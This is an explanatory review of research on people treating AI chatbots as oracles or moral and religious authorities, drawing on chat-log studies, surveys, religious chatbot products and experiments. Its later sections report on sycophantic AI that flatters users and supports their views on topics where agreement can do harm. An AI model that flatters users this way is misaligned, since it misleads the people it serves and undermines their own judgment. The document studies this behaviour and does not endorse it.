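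Roles also overlap, even for one person. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study of people who use ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, describes a woman who kept two Replikas, one as a "friend" and the other as a "mentor". The mentor knew all about the friend, and she used it almost as a counselor for that relationship. She had given the mentor its position herself, much as Ayrin did with her boyfriend, but she did it to get advice. Many of the ChatGPT users in the same study resisted emotional involvement, some because they worried about "losing control" by becoming dependent.

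A role can also change during a single conversation. *AROMA* (2026), which applies role theory to AI support for mental well-being, notes that people address the same system as therapist, coach, friend and informant, and that these roles may blend or drift. Someone might ask for interview tips, then for comfort, and finally for a decision about whether to take the job. Giving the whole conversation one label hides these changes, and much more is lost when a label covers a group of 67 conversations.

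Many people describe the AI without giving it a rank. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, collected descriptions in people's own words. One respondent called the AI a best friend, another called it merely a source of information, and a third wrote that it "offers options and it's usually right". The third respondent might follow the AI's advice more often than someone who calls it "Master", but that description would not count as authority projection.

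## Asking an AI to judge and decide without calling it master

Most people who ask an AI to judge or decide something for them, such as whether to take a job, don't call it "master" or any other title. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, such requests made up about 6% of conversations, more than 200 times the rate of severe authority projection on the same service a few months earlier. More than half were about health (27%) or careers (26%), followed by relationships (12%) and money (11%).

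Few of these people would register on the authority projection scale, which requires a statement about rank. Cheng and colleagues set out to measure what that scale leaves out, which they call using an AI as an oracle. This means asking it to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal matter. "Would I be wrong to leave?" is an oracle question, but "How much notice does my contract require?" is not, because the answer is in the contract.

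### Four requests and their counterparts

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions by whether the user is trying to understand someone, judge something, choose an action or write a message. In each case the user can ask the AI for an answer or for help reaching one. The examples below are theirs.

| The user's task | Oracle role | Non-oracle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
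| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

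Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, is thinking about quitting her job. She asks an AI, "Why do I dread Mondays so much?" (interpreter), then "Is it selfish to leave while we're short-staffed?" (evaluator), then "Should I quit?" (decision-maker), and finally "Write my resignation letter" (ghost-writer). By the end, the AI has explained her feelings, judged whether leaving is selfish, made the decision and written the letter.

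She could also have asked what commonly makes people dread work (contextualizer), how her colleagues and her family might each see her leaving now (deliberator), and what she could do besides quit and where each option might lead (strategist). Then she could have written the letter herself and asked the AI to shorten it (editor). She would have used the AI just as often and might have handed in much the same letter, but she would have picked the explanation, weighed the objections and made the choice herself.

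Some of the four oracle roles are weaker signs of deference than others. If Ruth has already decided to leave, asking for a resignation letter mostly saves her the work of writing it. The person in the ghost-writer example has also already decided not to go. The decision-maker role covers very small matters too, so "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" counts as much as "Should I quit?"

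Oracle use and authority projection can occur separately. "Should I quit?" is oracle use without authority projection. "Master, what are some ways I could spend the evening?" could be rated as severe authority projection, but it isn't oracle use because it only asks for options. Oracle use is more like disempowerment potential, because it concerns the judgments and decisions the user hands over rather than how the user ranks the AI.

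### Asking for a verdict and following it

People can ask an AI for a verdict without submitting to it. Ruth might type "Should I quit?" because she wants to hear the case against her plan, or to find out whether the answer disappoints her, as people sometimes do by flipping a coin. She may also have asked her sister and two colleagues. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, and others may have done so without mentioning it.

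Neither Anthropic nor Cheng and colleagues observed what people did with the answers. Anthropic says its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Cheng and colleagues don't say which questions are reasonable to hand over. They note that an answer's influence may be legitimate if it preserved the user's autonomy and served the user's goals, and that the question alone doesn't show whether it did. The AI's reply also matters, because an assistant can respond to "Should I quit?" with questions of its own. The researchers have tested ways to make such replies more likely.

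The wording of a message is also a poor guide to the motive behind it. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with an AI and privately note why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. Leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversations. One ordinary question about preparing for a trip came from someone who was anxious about having little experience of traveling abroad. Similarly, someone who asks "Should I quit?" may want a discussion, while someone who asks "What are my options?" may take whichever is listed first.

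### How reliable the labels are

To count oracle use, Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge, prompting it to label messages according to a written scheme. It assigned each message one of the eight roles, or marked it "not applicable" if it was a factual question, code, fiction or anything else that wasn't a subjective personal question.

Two experts then labeled 219 of the messages independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 between the model and one expert, 0.71 between the model and the other, and 0.67 between the two experts. So the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A better model might not do much better, because the categories leave room for disagreement.

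Each expert agreed with the judge on 94 (78%) of the 120 messages it had labeled as oracle use. This figure doesn't measure how often the judge's labels are right in everyday conversations, because the researchers deliberately included up to 30 messages from each category. To check for messages the judge had missed, an expert also reviewed 100 that it had marked "not applicable" and agreed on 98.

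The interpreter label is the least reliable. Of 30 messages that the judge labeled this way, one expert agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Some of the rest were requests for an evaluation, which is still oracle use, but one expert considered 12 of the 30 not to be oracle use at all, and the other considered 9 not to be. The judge often seems to have based the label on the topic. For example, it labeled "Do you think our relationship will be better" as a request for interpretation, while both experts considered it a request for a prediction, which belongs to the evaluator role.

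A constant error wouldn't create a trend, but a judge that reacts to the topic could record a false rise in requests for interpretation if people began to write more about their relationships. This calls for caution because the rise in these requests is one of the clearest trends in the study.

### Two public collections

Cheng and colleagues applied the judge to messages from WildChat (a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models), the conversations Jin and colleagues collected, and chat histories that volunteers donated.

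| Collection | Whose messages | Period | Messages labeled | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of ChatGPT models | February 2023 to May 2024 | 60,376 | 18% |
| ThoughtTrace | 1,058 paid participants | 2026 | 8,526 | 38% |
| Donated histories | 52 users of ChatGPT or Claude | December 2022 to August 2026 | 140,834 | 22% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. WildChat contained about 1.8 million English conversations, and the researchers first kept only messages with personal or subjective content. Of those, only 18%, about 11,000, were the kind of personal question they were looking for.

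In both public collections, people asked for the answer outright in over 90% of questions about beliefs (what something means, whether something is right). Questions about actions were more evenly divided. People choosing what to do asked for a decision about 45% of the time and for options the rest of the time. When the task was writing, people asked the AI to compose the text in 52% to 56% of cases.

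The 90% figure may reflect how people normally talk rather than any particular view of the AI's authority, so it is less alarming than it looks. People ordinarily ask a friend "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", and almost nobody asks which factors might shape whether the criticism was fair. The figures for choosing an action are more informative, because "What are my options?" is as natural to say as "What should I do?"

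#### WildChat

WildChat covers enough months to show change, but the evidence that oracle use increased is mixed. The abstract of the paper's first version, from September 2026, reported an increase. The revised version, from December, reports no significant change in the overall oracle share in WildChat.

Some individual roles did change as a share of the personal questions. Interpreter and evaluator requests each rose, while strategist requests fell. The two increases are only just statistically significant. If nothing had changed, a correlation with time as strong as theirs would still appear about 4% of the time, and because eight roles were tested, one or two such results are weak evidence. The fall in strategist requests is much less likely to be due to chance.

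The result also depends on whether requests for writing help are counted. When the researchers left out the ghost-writer and editor roles, the oracle share of the remaining personal questions rose significantly. Leaving them out is reasonable, since asking for a draft is the weakest sign of deference. But the oracle share of all messages still did not change significantly.

Findings from WildChat may also not apply to most people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found differences large enough that it warns against generalizing from WildChat to the average chatbot user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset overrepresents heavy users. It also ends in May 2024, before most current models existed.

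#### ThoughtTrace

ThoughtTrace is more recent and includes participants' ages and sexes. Jin and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned each one of 20 models without telling them which. Every participant chose two tasks and had ten minutes for each. The most common subjects were travel, food and other everyday matters.

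These requests are real, but they weren't made in private. Participants knew that researchers would see what they wrote, and they had to annotate it as they went. Many of the decision requests may have been for things like a travel itinerary rather than advice about a marriage. If so, ThoughtTrace is a better guide to how people phrase ordinary requests than to how they handle serious decisions.

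Men made oracle requests more often than women, people under 34 more often than older people, and people who used AI at least weekly more often than those who used it less. Only age and sex were significant predictors when the researchers also accounted for education, AI use and topic.

The differences are probably small. With about 1,000 participants and groups of similar size, the reported result for sex corresponds to a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen man would have a higher oracle share than a randomly chosen woman only about 56% of the time. The sample also leans toward people aged 18 to 34 with university degrees, and a single round of data collection can't show whether today's younger users will ask for fewer verdicts as they get older.

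### Fifty-two private histories

The donated histories come closest to showing what people ask when no researcher is involved. Through Prolific, Cheng and colleagues recruited Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that labeled each message and charted the results for them, then sent the researchers the labels but not the conversations.

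The 52 are therefore people who use AI a good deal for personal questions and were willing to let a program read everything they had asked. That willingness is unusual. Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Wrapped* that people may feel exposed or judged when they share chat logs, even under strong privacy protection. The bias could go either way, because heavy users may be more comfortable with such a tool, while those with the most embarrassing histories may have dropped out.

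Oracle requests about work and study outnumbered those about relationships by more than four to one. In both areas, donors asked for an answer rather than help in finding one in roughly half of their personal questions or slightly more. When the researchers asked why they turned to AI with such questions, 81% of donors said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental. These are mainly reasons of convenience, and a person can have all of them without believing that the AI is wise. Still, how people think of the AI may play a part. In an experiment by the same team, participants made more oracle requests to a partner labeled as an AI than to one labeled as a human.

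#### A rise among personal questions

Across the donors as a group, the oracle share of personal questions rose steadily from 2022 to 2026. On its own, this rise could be misleading because the group changed. The earliest three months contain 82 messages from 3 people, and the latest three contain 23,714 messages from all 52. If later donors asked for verdicts more often than earlier ones, the share would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

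To deal with this, the researchers compared each donor only with themselves. Their model can be written as:

log-odds of an oracle request = the donor's own baseline + β × years

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a personal question is an oracle request. Each donor has a separate baseline, so differences between people can't affect β, the average yearly change within a person. The odds ratio was 1.40 a year, so the odds grew by 40% annually. At that rate, someone who began with 40% of their personal questions in oracle form would reach about 48% after one year and 57% after two.

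This is the best evidence that people's habits change as they use AI. It is somewhat surprising, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that users' habits tend to persist. However, they studied the kinds of tasks people brought and the complexity of their messages, not requests for verdicts.

#### A flat share of all messages

When the researchers counted oracle requests as a share of everything the donors typed, including code and factual questions, the within-person rise almost disappeared. The odds ratio was 1.09 per year, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

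Both results can be true. Suppose someone sends 100 messages one year, including 20 personal questions, of which 8 are oracle requests. The next year they again send 100 messages, including 17 personal questions, of which 8 are oracle requests. Oracle requests have risen from 40% to 47% of personal questions but are still 8% of all messages. This person asks for as many verdicts as before but asks less often for options, perspectives or edits.

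Unlike in this example, the real donors used AI much more as time went on, so the number of verdicts they asked for went up even with a flat share. For someone worried about the effect on a person's life, the number may matter more than the share, because asking for more code lowers the share without reducing the number of decisions the person hands over.

The share stayed flat partly because donors asked for less ghost-writing. With both writing roles excluded, the within-person odds rose by 30% a year among all messages and by 58% a year among personal questions. Here too, the result depends heavily on whether a request for a draft counts as deference.

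Requests for judgments grew fastest from September 2024 to August 2026. The odds that a message asked the AI to evaluate something rose by 81% a year in conversations about work and study, and doubled each year in conversations about relationships. Requests for decisions didn't change significantly in either area. They had grown as a share of personal questions over the full period, but the more recent figures, which count all messages, give little evidence that people are handing over more of their choices. The recent figures fit better with people increasingly asking whether they or others were in the right.

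Changes in the models may be part of the cause, along with the donors' habits. ChatGPT in late 2022 was far weaker than the assistants of 2026, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't fully separate changes in users from changes in models. Newer assistants may offer several options even when the user asks for one answer, so users may have less need to request them. In that case, a donor could type "Should I…?" more often while still getting the same kind of help. The researchers also reanalyzed a three-week trial and found that a chatbot's behavior can affect what people ask of it.

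### What the donors believed about themselves

Before uploading their histories, donors said which of the eight roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked those roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. Random guessing would have produced 6 or 7 correct answers.

Donors mostly erred by ranking oracle roles too low. Decision-maker was the most common role in their histories, but they ranked it third. They ranked deliberator second, though this role, in which the AI lays out considerations without choosing, was the second least common. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor placed it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. Limiting the histories to the same six months did not change the pattern.

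Poor memory or a wish to appear independent could explain some of this. But the donors and the judge may also have disagreed about what a question meant. The survey described the strategist role as "Help me think through possible options or next steps" and the decision-maker role as "Decide what I should do." If Ruth had typed "Should I quit?" and then argued with the answer for half an hour, she might well have chosen the strategist description, with good reason. The researchers recognize this possibility, though they tried to reduce it by describing the roles in plain language.

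In the survey afterward, 92% of the donors agreed that the tool's account accurately reflected their use, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise in their written comments. One had known that they relied on AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" A third said they doubted themselves a great deal and worried about saying or doing the wrong thing. That person's self-doubt may have led them to ask for verdicts as much as it resulted from asking.

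When the researchers asked donors to name one change they would make, 19 said they wanted to use AI less as an oracle. Sixteen planned to change how they made decisions, for example by trusting their instincts more, and three planned to change how they worded their requests. Seven others wanted to use AI for more things, six wanted to share less personal information, and six intended to change nothing.

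The study's wording may have encouraged some of these intentions. The researchers avoided mentioning possible harms, but their charts labeled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself." Few people would be proud to find themselves mostly in the first group. Asking people for one change also encourages them to name one. Nobody checked whether the 19 followed through.

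Asked separately about their overall AI use, 25 of the 52 said the amount was about right, 23 said it was more than they would like, and 4 said it was less. This is consistent with 19 donors wanting to cut oracle use, because a person can be content with how much they use ChatGPT and still want to ask it different questions.

Few donors wanted the AI to stop giving opinions. When asked how it should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned toward being told what to do. Some donors' preferences varied with circumstances. One described handing decisions to AI when under stress or facing something big, then wanting to figure things out alone once life returned to normal.

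## Surveys of who trusts AI as a moral or religious guide

Chat histories seldom show how much weight people gave an assistant's answers, but researchers can ask about that directly in surveys. The most relevant surveys cover moral and religious advice, where people have long recognized authorities and where some Claude users even called the assistant "Lord" or "goddess".

### Religion and moral advice from chatbots

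*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people do take moral questions to chatbots, even though they already have scripture and clergy and the Vatican has warned against putting AI in God's place. The team, which includes the psychologists Liane Young and David DeSteno, surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They recruited both groups through Prolific, balanced them by sex, age, ethnicity and politics, and registered their hypothesis in advance.

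Participants reported how often they prayed and how often they attended services, and the average of the two was their score for religious behavior. They also reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. Both scales ran from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice. The controls in the table are age, education, income, social status and political orientation.

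| Result | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of religious behavior with asking a chatbot for moral advice | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rise in asking per point of religious behavior, with controls | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rise in perceived authority per point, without controls | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Rise in perceived authority per point, with controls | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |

Religious behavior is consistently linked to asking chatbots for moral advice. Each additional point on the religious behavior scale goes with a 0.30-point higher score on the advice scale, so someone who prays and attends services daily would score 1.8 points higher than someone who never does either. But religious behavior accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in advice scores, so how often someone prays is a poor predictor of whether they ask a chatbot about right and wrong.

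The evidence that religious people see chatbots as moral authorities is weaker. In the September survey, the link between being religious and holding this view shrank by more than half after applying the controls and could have been due to chance. The researchers also dropped the word "accurate" from "giving accurate moral advice" between the surveys, which makes the two results harder to compare.

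The controls did not include how much people use AI for other things, and religious Americans may simply use it more. Barna, a research company that surveys Americans about faith, found that 44% of practicing Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. People who regularly ask ChatGPT about recipes or taxes are more likely to ask it about a moral problem too, whatever they believe about its authority.

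Both samples were also mostly Christian. Each included only four Muslims and four Jews, so the results say little about other religions.

### A habit of asking for advice

Zheng and colleagues tested several explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things operates through other factors. Their main candidate was a general habit of seeking moral advice, measured by how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious.

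In March, general advice-seeking accounted for 72% of the link between religious behavior and asking a chatbot, and perceived authority accounted for 21%. In September, the shares were 45% and 23%. In the March data, each additional point of religious behavior was associated with 0.256 more points of general advice-seeking, and each additional point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 more points of asking a chatbot. Multiplying these gives 0.226, which is 72% of the total link of 0.316. The same calculation for perceived authority gives 0.067.

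So the devout participants asked chatbots more often largely because they asked everyone more often. The estimated share explained by authority may be too high, because the mediation analysis left out the demographic controls that weakened the September result.

Religious participants also scored much higher on deference to authority in general. Once the researchers accounted for the other factors, neither this deference nor a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike helped explain the link between being religious and consulting chatbots. Belief in objective moral truth explained almost none of the link even by itself.

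DeSteno (2026) described the findings more strongly in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, a Washington Post opinion piece from July. He wrote that more religious people were more likely to view chatbots as having moral authority and "as a result" sought their guidance more often, even after adjusting for how much people sought moral advice from any source. The indirect link through perceived moral authority did remain after that adjustment, but the overall link between religiousness and seeking guidance from chatbots shrank from 0.32 to 0.06 in March and from 0.36 to 0.12 in September. The remaining 0.06 in March could be due to chance.

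"As a result" also goes further than the data, because everyone answered all the questions at one time and the order of events is unknown. Getting a helpful answer from ChatGPT about a family quarrel, for example, may lead someone to start seeing it as an authority. DeSteno added that believers are more inclined to embrace AI as a source of "divinely sanctioned knowledge", but none of the paper's measures concerns divine sanction.

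Zheng and colleagues think religious people consult AI alongside their other advisers rather than instead of them. In September, the link between religious behavior and asking a chatbot was stronger among people with easier access to other advisers. This is weak evidence, because the pattern didn't appear when the researchers used people's own descriptions of how religious they were. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also describes more than 20 online discussions in which people turned to AI to interpret religious texts and talk about meaning because they had no accessible human guidance. Several participants in the wider discussions doubted that AI should shape anyone's moral or religious beliefs.

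### Emotional support and the "1 in 10" figure

A more widely quoted finding is that 10% of US adults ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice". It comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports the share by age as 20% for those 18 to 29, 13% for those 30 to 49, 4% for those 50 to 64 and 2% for those 65 and over.

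People can get support from a chatbot without treating it as an authority. A student who complains to ChatGPT about a breakup, feels better and ignores its suggestions would answer yes to Pew's question, and so would a student who broke up with her boyfriend because ChatGPT told her to. Because the question used the word "ever", it also counts someone who tried this once the same as someone who does it every night. Medical advice, which 20% of adults got from chatbots, is arguably closer to deference, since people usually ask a medical question to act on the answer, but Pew didn't ask whether they followed the advice.

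In October 2026, Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) misrepresented the 10% figure in a headline claiming that "1 in 10 Americans are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". The article itself, by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, says only that 10% of Americans use chatbots for "emotional support or companionship", and cites Pew. Pew's 10% is for support or advice. Pew Research Center's published list of questions and answers, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), has companionship as a separate item, at 4% of adults. None of the listed questions mentions prophecy, religion or moral guidance.

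### Chatbots compared with pastors

Of these national surveys, Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people treat AI as an authority. In November 2025, 30% of the 1,514 US adults surveyed agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Agreement was 34% among practicing Christians, 39% in Generation Z and 44% among Millennials.

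The question is flawed because an atheist who thinks pastors and chatbots are equally useless on spiritual matters could truthfully agree. Practicing Christians are less likely to mean it that way, so their 34% is more informative than the 30% for everyone. But even the Christians who agreed were rating AI as equal to a pastor, not above one.

Many of the same people were worried. Among practicing Christians, 83% were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture and 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. About a third had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the previous month, but the Bible questions could include factual ones, such as who wrote the Letter to the Romans.

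Barna gives little evidence for the "is becoming" in the title, since it reports a single survey of adults and no earlier figure to compare it with. It produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Chatbots that speak as gurus, gods and scriptures

Some developers build the authority into the product. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes chatbots from two well-known gurus and one from a web developer in India. The Catholic service in the table comes from The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*

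| Product | Maker | What the user gets | Material behind the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle of the Mind | Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru | An AI feature that answers questions | Sadhguru's teachings |
| Digital Deepak | Deepak Chopra, a self-help guru in California | An AI version of Chopra | His talks and writings |
| GitaGPT | Vikas Sahu, who builds websites for a living | Avatars of the god Krishna | The Bhagavad Gita |
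| Magisterium AI | Longbeard, a technology company | Answers about Catholicism | 27,000 documents connected to the Church |

Longbeard claims up to 100,000 monthly users. RealClearReligion's *People Are Seeking God in Chatbots* (2025) puts the number of people using religious apps as a whole in the tens of millions, but someone can use such an app while deferring to it very little. The article's example is Delphine Collins, a preschool teacher in Detroit who turned to a spiritual chatbot after a killing at the McDonald's where she used to have breakfast. The chatbot offered her a psalm, and she said it helped.

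Users of general assistants also give practical reasons for turning to them. When the niece of Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, died in a car crash, a prominent guru told the grieving mother that the death was karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan thought this was cruel. The family turned to chatbots instead, and she told the Associated Press that this was easier because "ChatGPT is not judging you". They have since found a kinder guru, but he has limited time. The family used their own judgment to reject a spiritual authority's answer and were looking for comfort, so their story is weak evidence that people submit to AI.

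Sahu, by contrast, trusts GitaGPT because it draws on the word of God, and asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But the chatbot writes new sentences about situations that the scripture never mentions, and a believer can revere the text while doubting whether the program applies it correctly. In the Gita, Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives. A chatbot that applied this literally to someone's inheritance dispute would be giving terrible advice. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University, argues more generally that people need a community and a context to interpret a sacred text.

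Other objections concern what a chatbot can't provide even when its answers are sound. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) quotes the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, who grants that AI may help with information and insight but says it "can't actually transmit spirituality". Noreen Herzfeld, a theology professor in Minnesota, thinks spiritual awakening requires physical presence. According to Religion Unplugged's *Chatbots And The Soul*, DeSteno has similarly argued that religion relies on emotions such as gratitude and awe for moral growth, and that these emotions require a body. These objections apply most strongly to people who want a spiritual teacher, and less to someone who only wants to know whether a lie would be wrong.

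Most religious chatbots have no official approval from religious leaders, according to Open Forum. The makers of a Sikh chatbot said they "fully" respected the SGPC, a body that manages Sikh places of worship, and had never intended to disobey any Sikh directive. According to Zheng and colleagues, Catholic.com removed its AI priest's clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash. Both cases suggest that religious institutions can still limit what makers claim for their chatbots, at least when the makers want the institutions' approval.

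General assistants draw almost the opposite complaint. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the Rev. John Paul Kimes of the University of Notre Dame objects to AI leaving religious voices out of important conversations.

### Whether opacity makes a chatbot seem like an oracle

Keane warned about giving moral authority to "godbots" in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023). Keane and Tewari have since argued that people credit AI with authority partly because neither users nor designers can trace how a model reaches its answers. They compare this effect to that of traditional oracles, which often depend on chance. In the Hindu Ram Shalaka, a person with a question puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse of scripture. Nobody can explain how the random choice connects to the answer, so the answer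 seems to come from beyond human limits and to serve no one's interests.

The surveys give this argument little support, although none tested it directly. Chatbots are about equally opaque to religious and secular users, so opacity alone can't explain why religious people consult them more. It might help explain the difference if religious people were more willing to accept guidance whose workings they can't inspect. But then perceived authority should explain much of the difference, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' data, a habit of asking for advice explained far more than perceived authority did.

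People's stated reasons don't fit the argument well either. Vaidyanathan and most of Cheng and colleagues' donors mentioned availability and the absence of judgment. Sahu trusts GitaGPT because he knows which book is behind it, and Magisterium AI limits its sources to Church documents. Both appeal to a known source, which is nearly the opposite of mystery. But people may not recognize that opacity impresses them, so the fact that they don't mention it doesn't refute the argument.

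*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it came with reasons. So people don't seem to need an explanation before they take moral advice. But the experiment doesn't show that advice gains authority when it lacks an explanation, and a chatbot's inner workings remain opaque even when it gives reasons.

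The part about serving no one's interests is more convincing. Bucar says that people see chatbots as less biased than clergy because they distrust religious institutions, partly over sexual abuse scandals. But the comparison with oracles also exposes a danger, because a chatbot adapts to whoever is asking and can flatter them, which a random square in a grid can't do. In Comment's *The Perfect Mirror*, a writer describes a chatbot that first advised him on winning more notoriety for his work. He told it that this made him want to vomit and asked for counsel from scripture and the Christian desert tradition. It then gave him what he calls perhaps "the best counsel I have ever received", though he had chosen the tradition himself. The chatbot also, rightly, kept telling him to talk to his wife and his spiritual director.

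Shipley, in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, instead compares AI to a leader with charisma. Charisma, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, depends on followers believing that a leader has exceptional qualities, and it doesn't require the leader's methods to be hidden. A study could separate the two ideas by explaining to half of a group how chatbots produce answers. If opacity matters, that half should then rate the chatbots' authority lower.

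### What people can report about themselves

Whether someone trusts a chatbot as an authority is partly a private belief, so asking them is the most direct way to find out. Zheng and colleagues found similar correlations in two separate groups six months apart, so the link between people's answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

Their answers about frequency are less reliable. Most of Cheng and colleagues' donors misjudged their own use of AI, and answering "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" requires the same kind of recall, as well as a decision about what counts as moral. If two sisters each ask ChatGPT whether to lend money to their brother, the devout one may remember asking a moral question while the secular one remembers asking about money. The devout sister would then report seeking more moral advice from every source, including AI, even if both sisters behaved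 the same way.

Some people also tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. If such people are more common among the religious, this would inflate both the link between religiosity and asking chatbots and the apparent role of general advice-seeking. Zheng and colleagues note that religious participants may also underreport asking a chatbot because they think their community would disapprove, which would make the link look weaker. It would help to measure how much each of these matters using chat histories that participants agreed to share, with one set of rules for labeling moral questions.

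Even if people accurately report asking a chatbot for moral advice, their reports don't show whether they followed it. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that people who seek such advice follow it.

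## Experiments on why people defer and whether they follow the advice

Researchers can test whether people defer to an adviser because it is an AI, and whether they follow its advice, by randomly assigning people to different advisers and comparing the results.

### A partner labeled AI or human

In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise or get back in touch with an old friend. Each participant wrote an opening message about the dilemma and noted which way they were leaning. The researchers then told 266 of them that they would chat with an AI and the other 254 that they would chat with another participant.

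People who thought their partner was an AI made more oracle requests, in which they asked for a verdict or decision rather than for help reaching their own.

| Measure | Partner labeled AI | Partner labeled human |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle requests, as a share of messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Requests for a decision, as a share of messages | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| People who made at least one oracle request | 65.4% | 51.2% |
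| People who made two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |

In a chat of seven messages, this works out to about 1.4 oracle requests to the "AI" and 0.8 to the "human".

Both groups saw replies from the same three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In the "human" group, the researchers instructed the models to play a participant and added delays to make this believable. The two groups therefore saw different replies as well as different labels, so the label may not have caused the difference by itself.

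Suppose Ruth, the pharmacist who is thinking about quitting, describes her problem to each partner. The model playing a stranger might write, "ugh, been there, what's your boss like?", and she would answer. The assistant might set out three options, and she would naturally ask which is best. She would make an oracle request only to the assistant, even if she had the same opinion of both partners.

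To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each person's second message, sent after only one reply. Oracle requests made up 16.9% of these messages in the AI group and 7.9% in the human group. That makes it more plausible that the label had an effect, but even one reply can affect what someone writes next. A cleaner test would give both groups identical replies.

Most participants believed the "human" was a real person. Sixty-eight found it somewhat or very unbelievable, but the difference in oracle requests remained when these participants were left out.

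The people who talked to the "AI" asked for more verdicts, but they changed their minds no more than the others did and rated their partner about equally trustworthy. Across both groups, people who made at least one oracle request moved about 30% further from their original leaning than people who made none. The requests may have led to the larger shift, or people who were less sure to begin with may have both asked more and moved more.

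### How an AI's replies affect what people ask

An AI's manner can also affect how often people ask it for verdicts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal matters with a version of GPT-4o in 12 conversations over three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI that supported the user's views, a challenging AI that pointed out flaws in them, or a balanced AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

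Cheng and colleagues later labeled 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these people. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% of messages to the challenging AI and 4.4% of messages to the balanced AI. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The average person sent about 94 messages, so a gap of one percentage point amounts to about one extra oracle request per person in three weeks.

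Flattery and criticism may have had the same effect because both involve taking a position. The researchers rated the replies and found that the sycophantic and challenging AIs supplied interpretations and decisions more often than the balanced one. A user who is told "You were right to cut her off" or "You were unfair to her" learns that this AI gives verdicts, and may ask for another.

The reasons may also differ. Over time, people increasingly asked the sycophantic AI to interpret people's feelings or motives, and Cheng and colleagues suggest they did so because it made them feel understood. Those using the challenging AI made more requests for it to judge right and wrong. A person whose views are constantly criticized might well start asking whether they were wrong.

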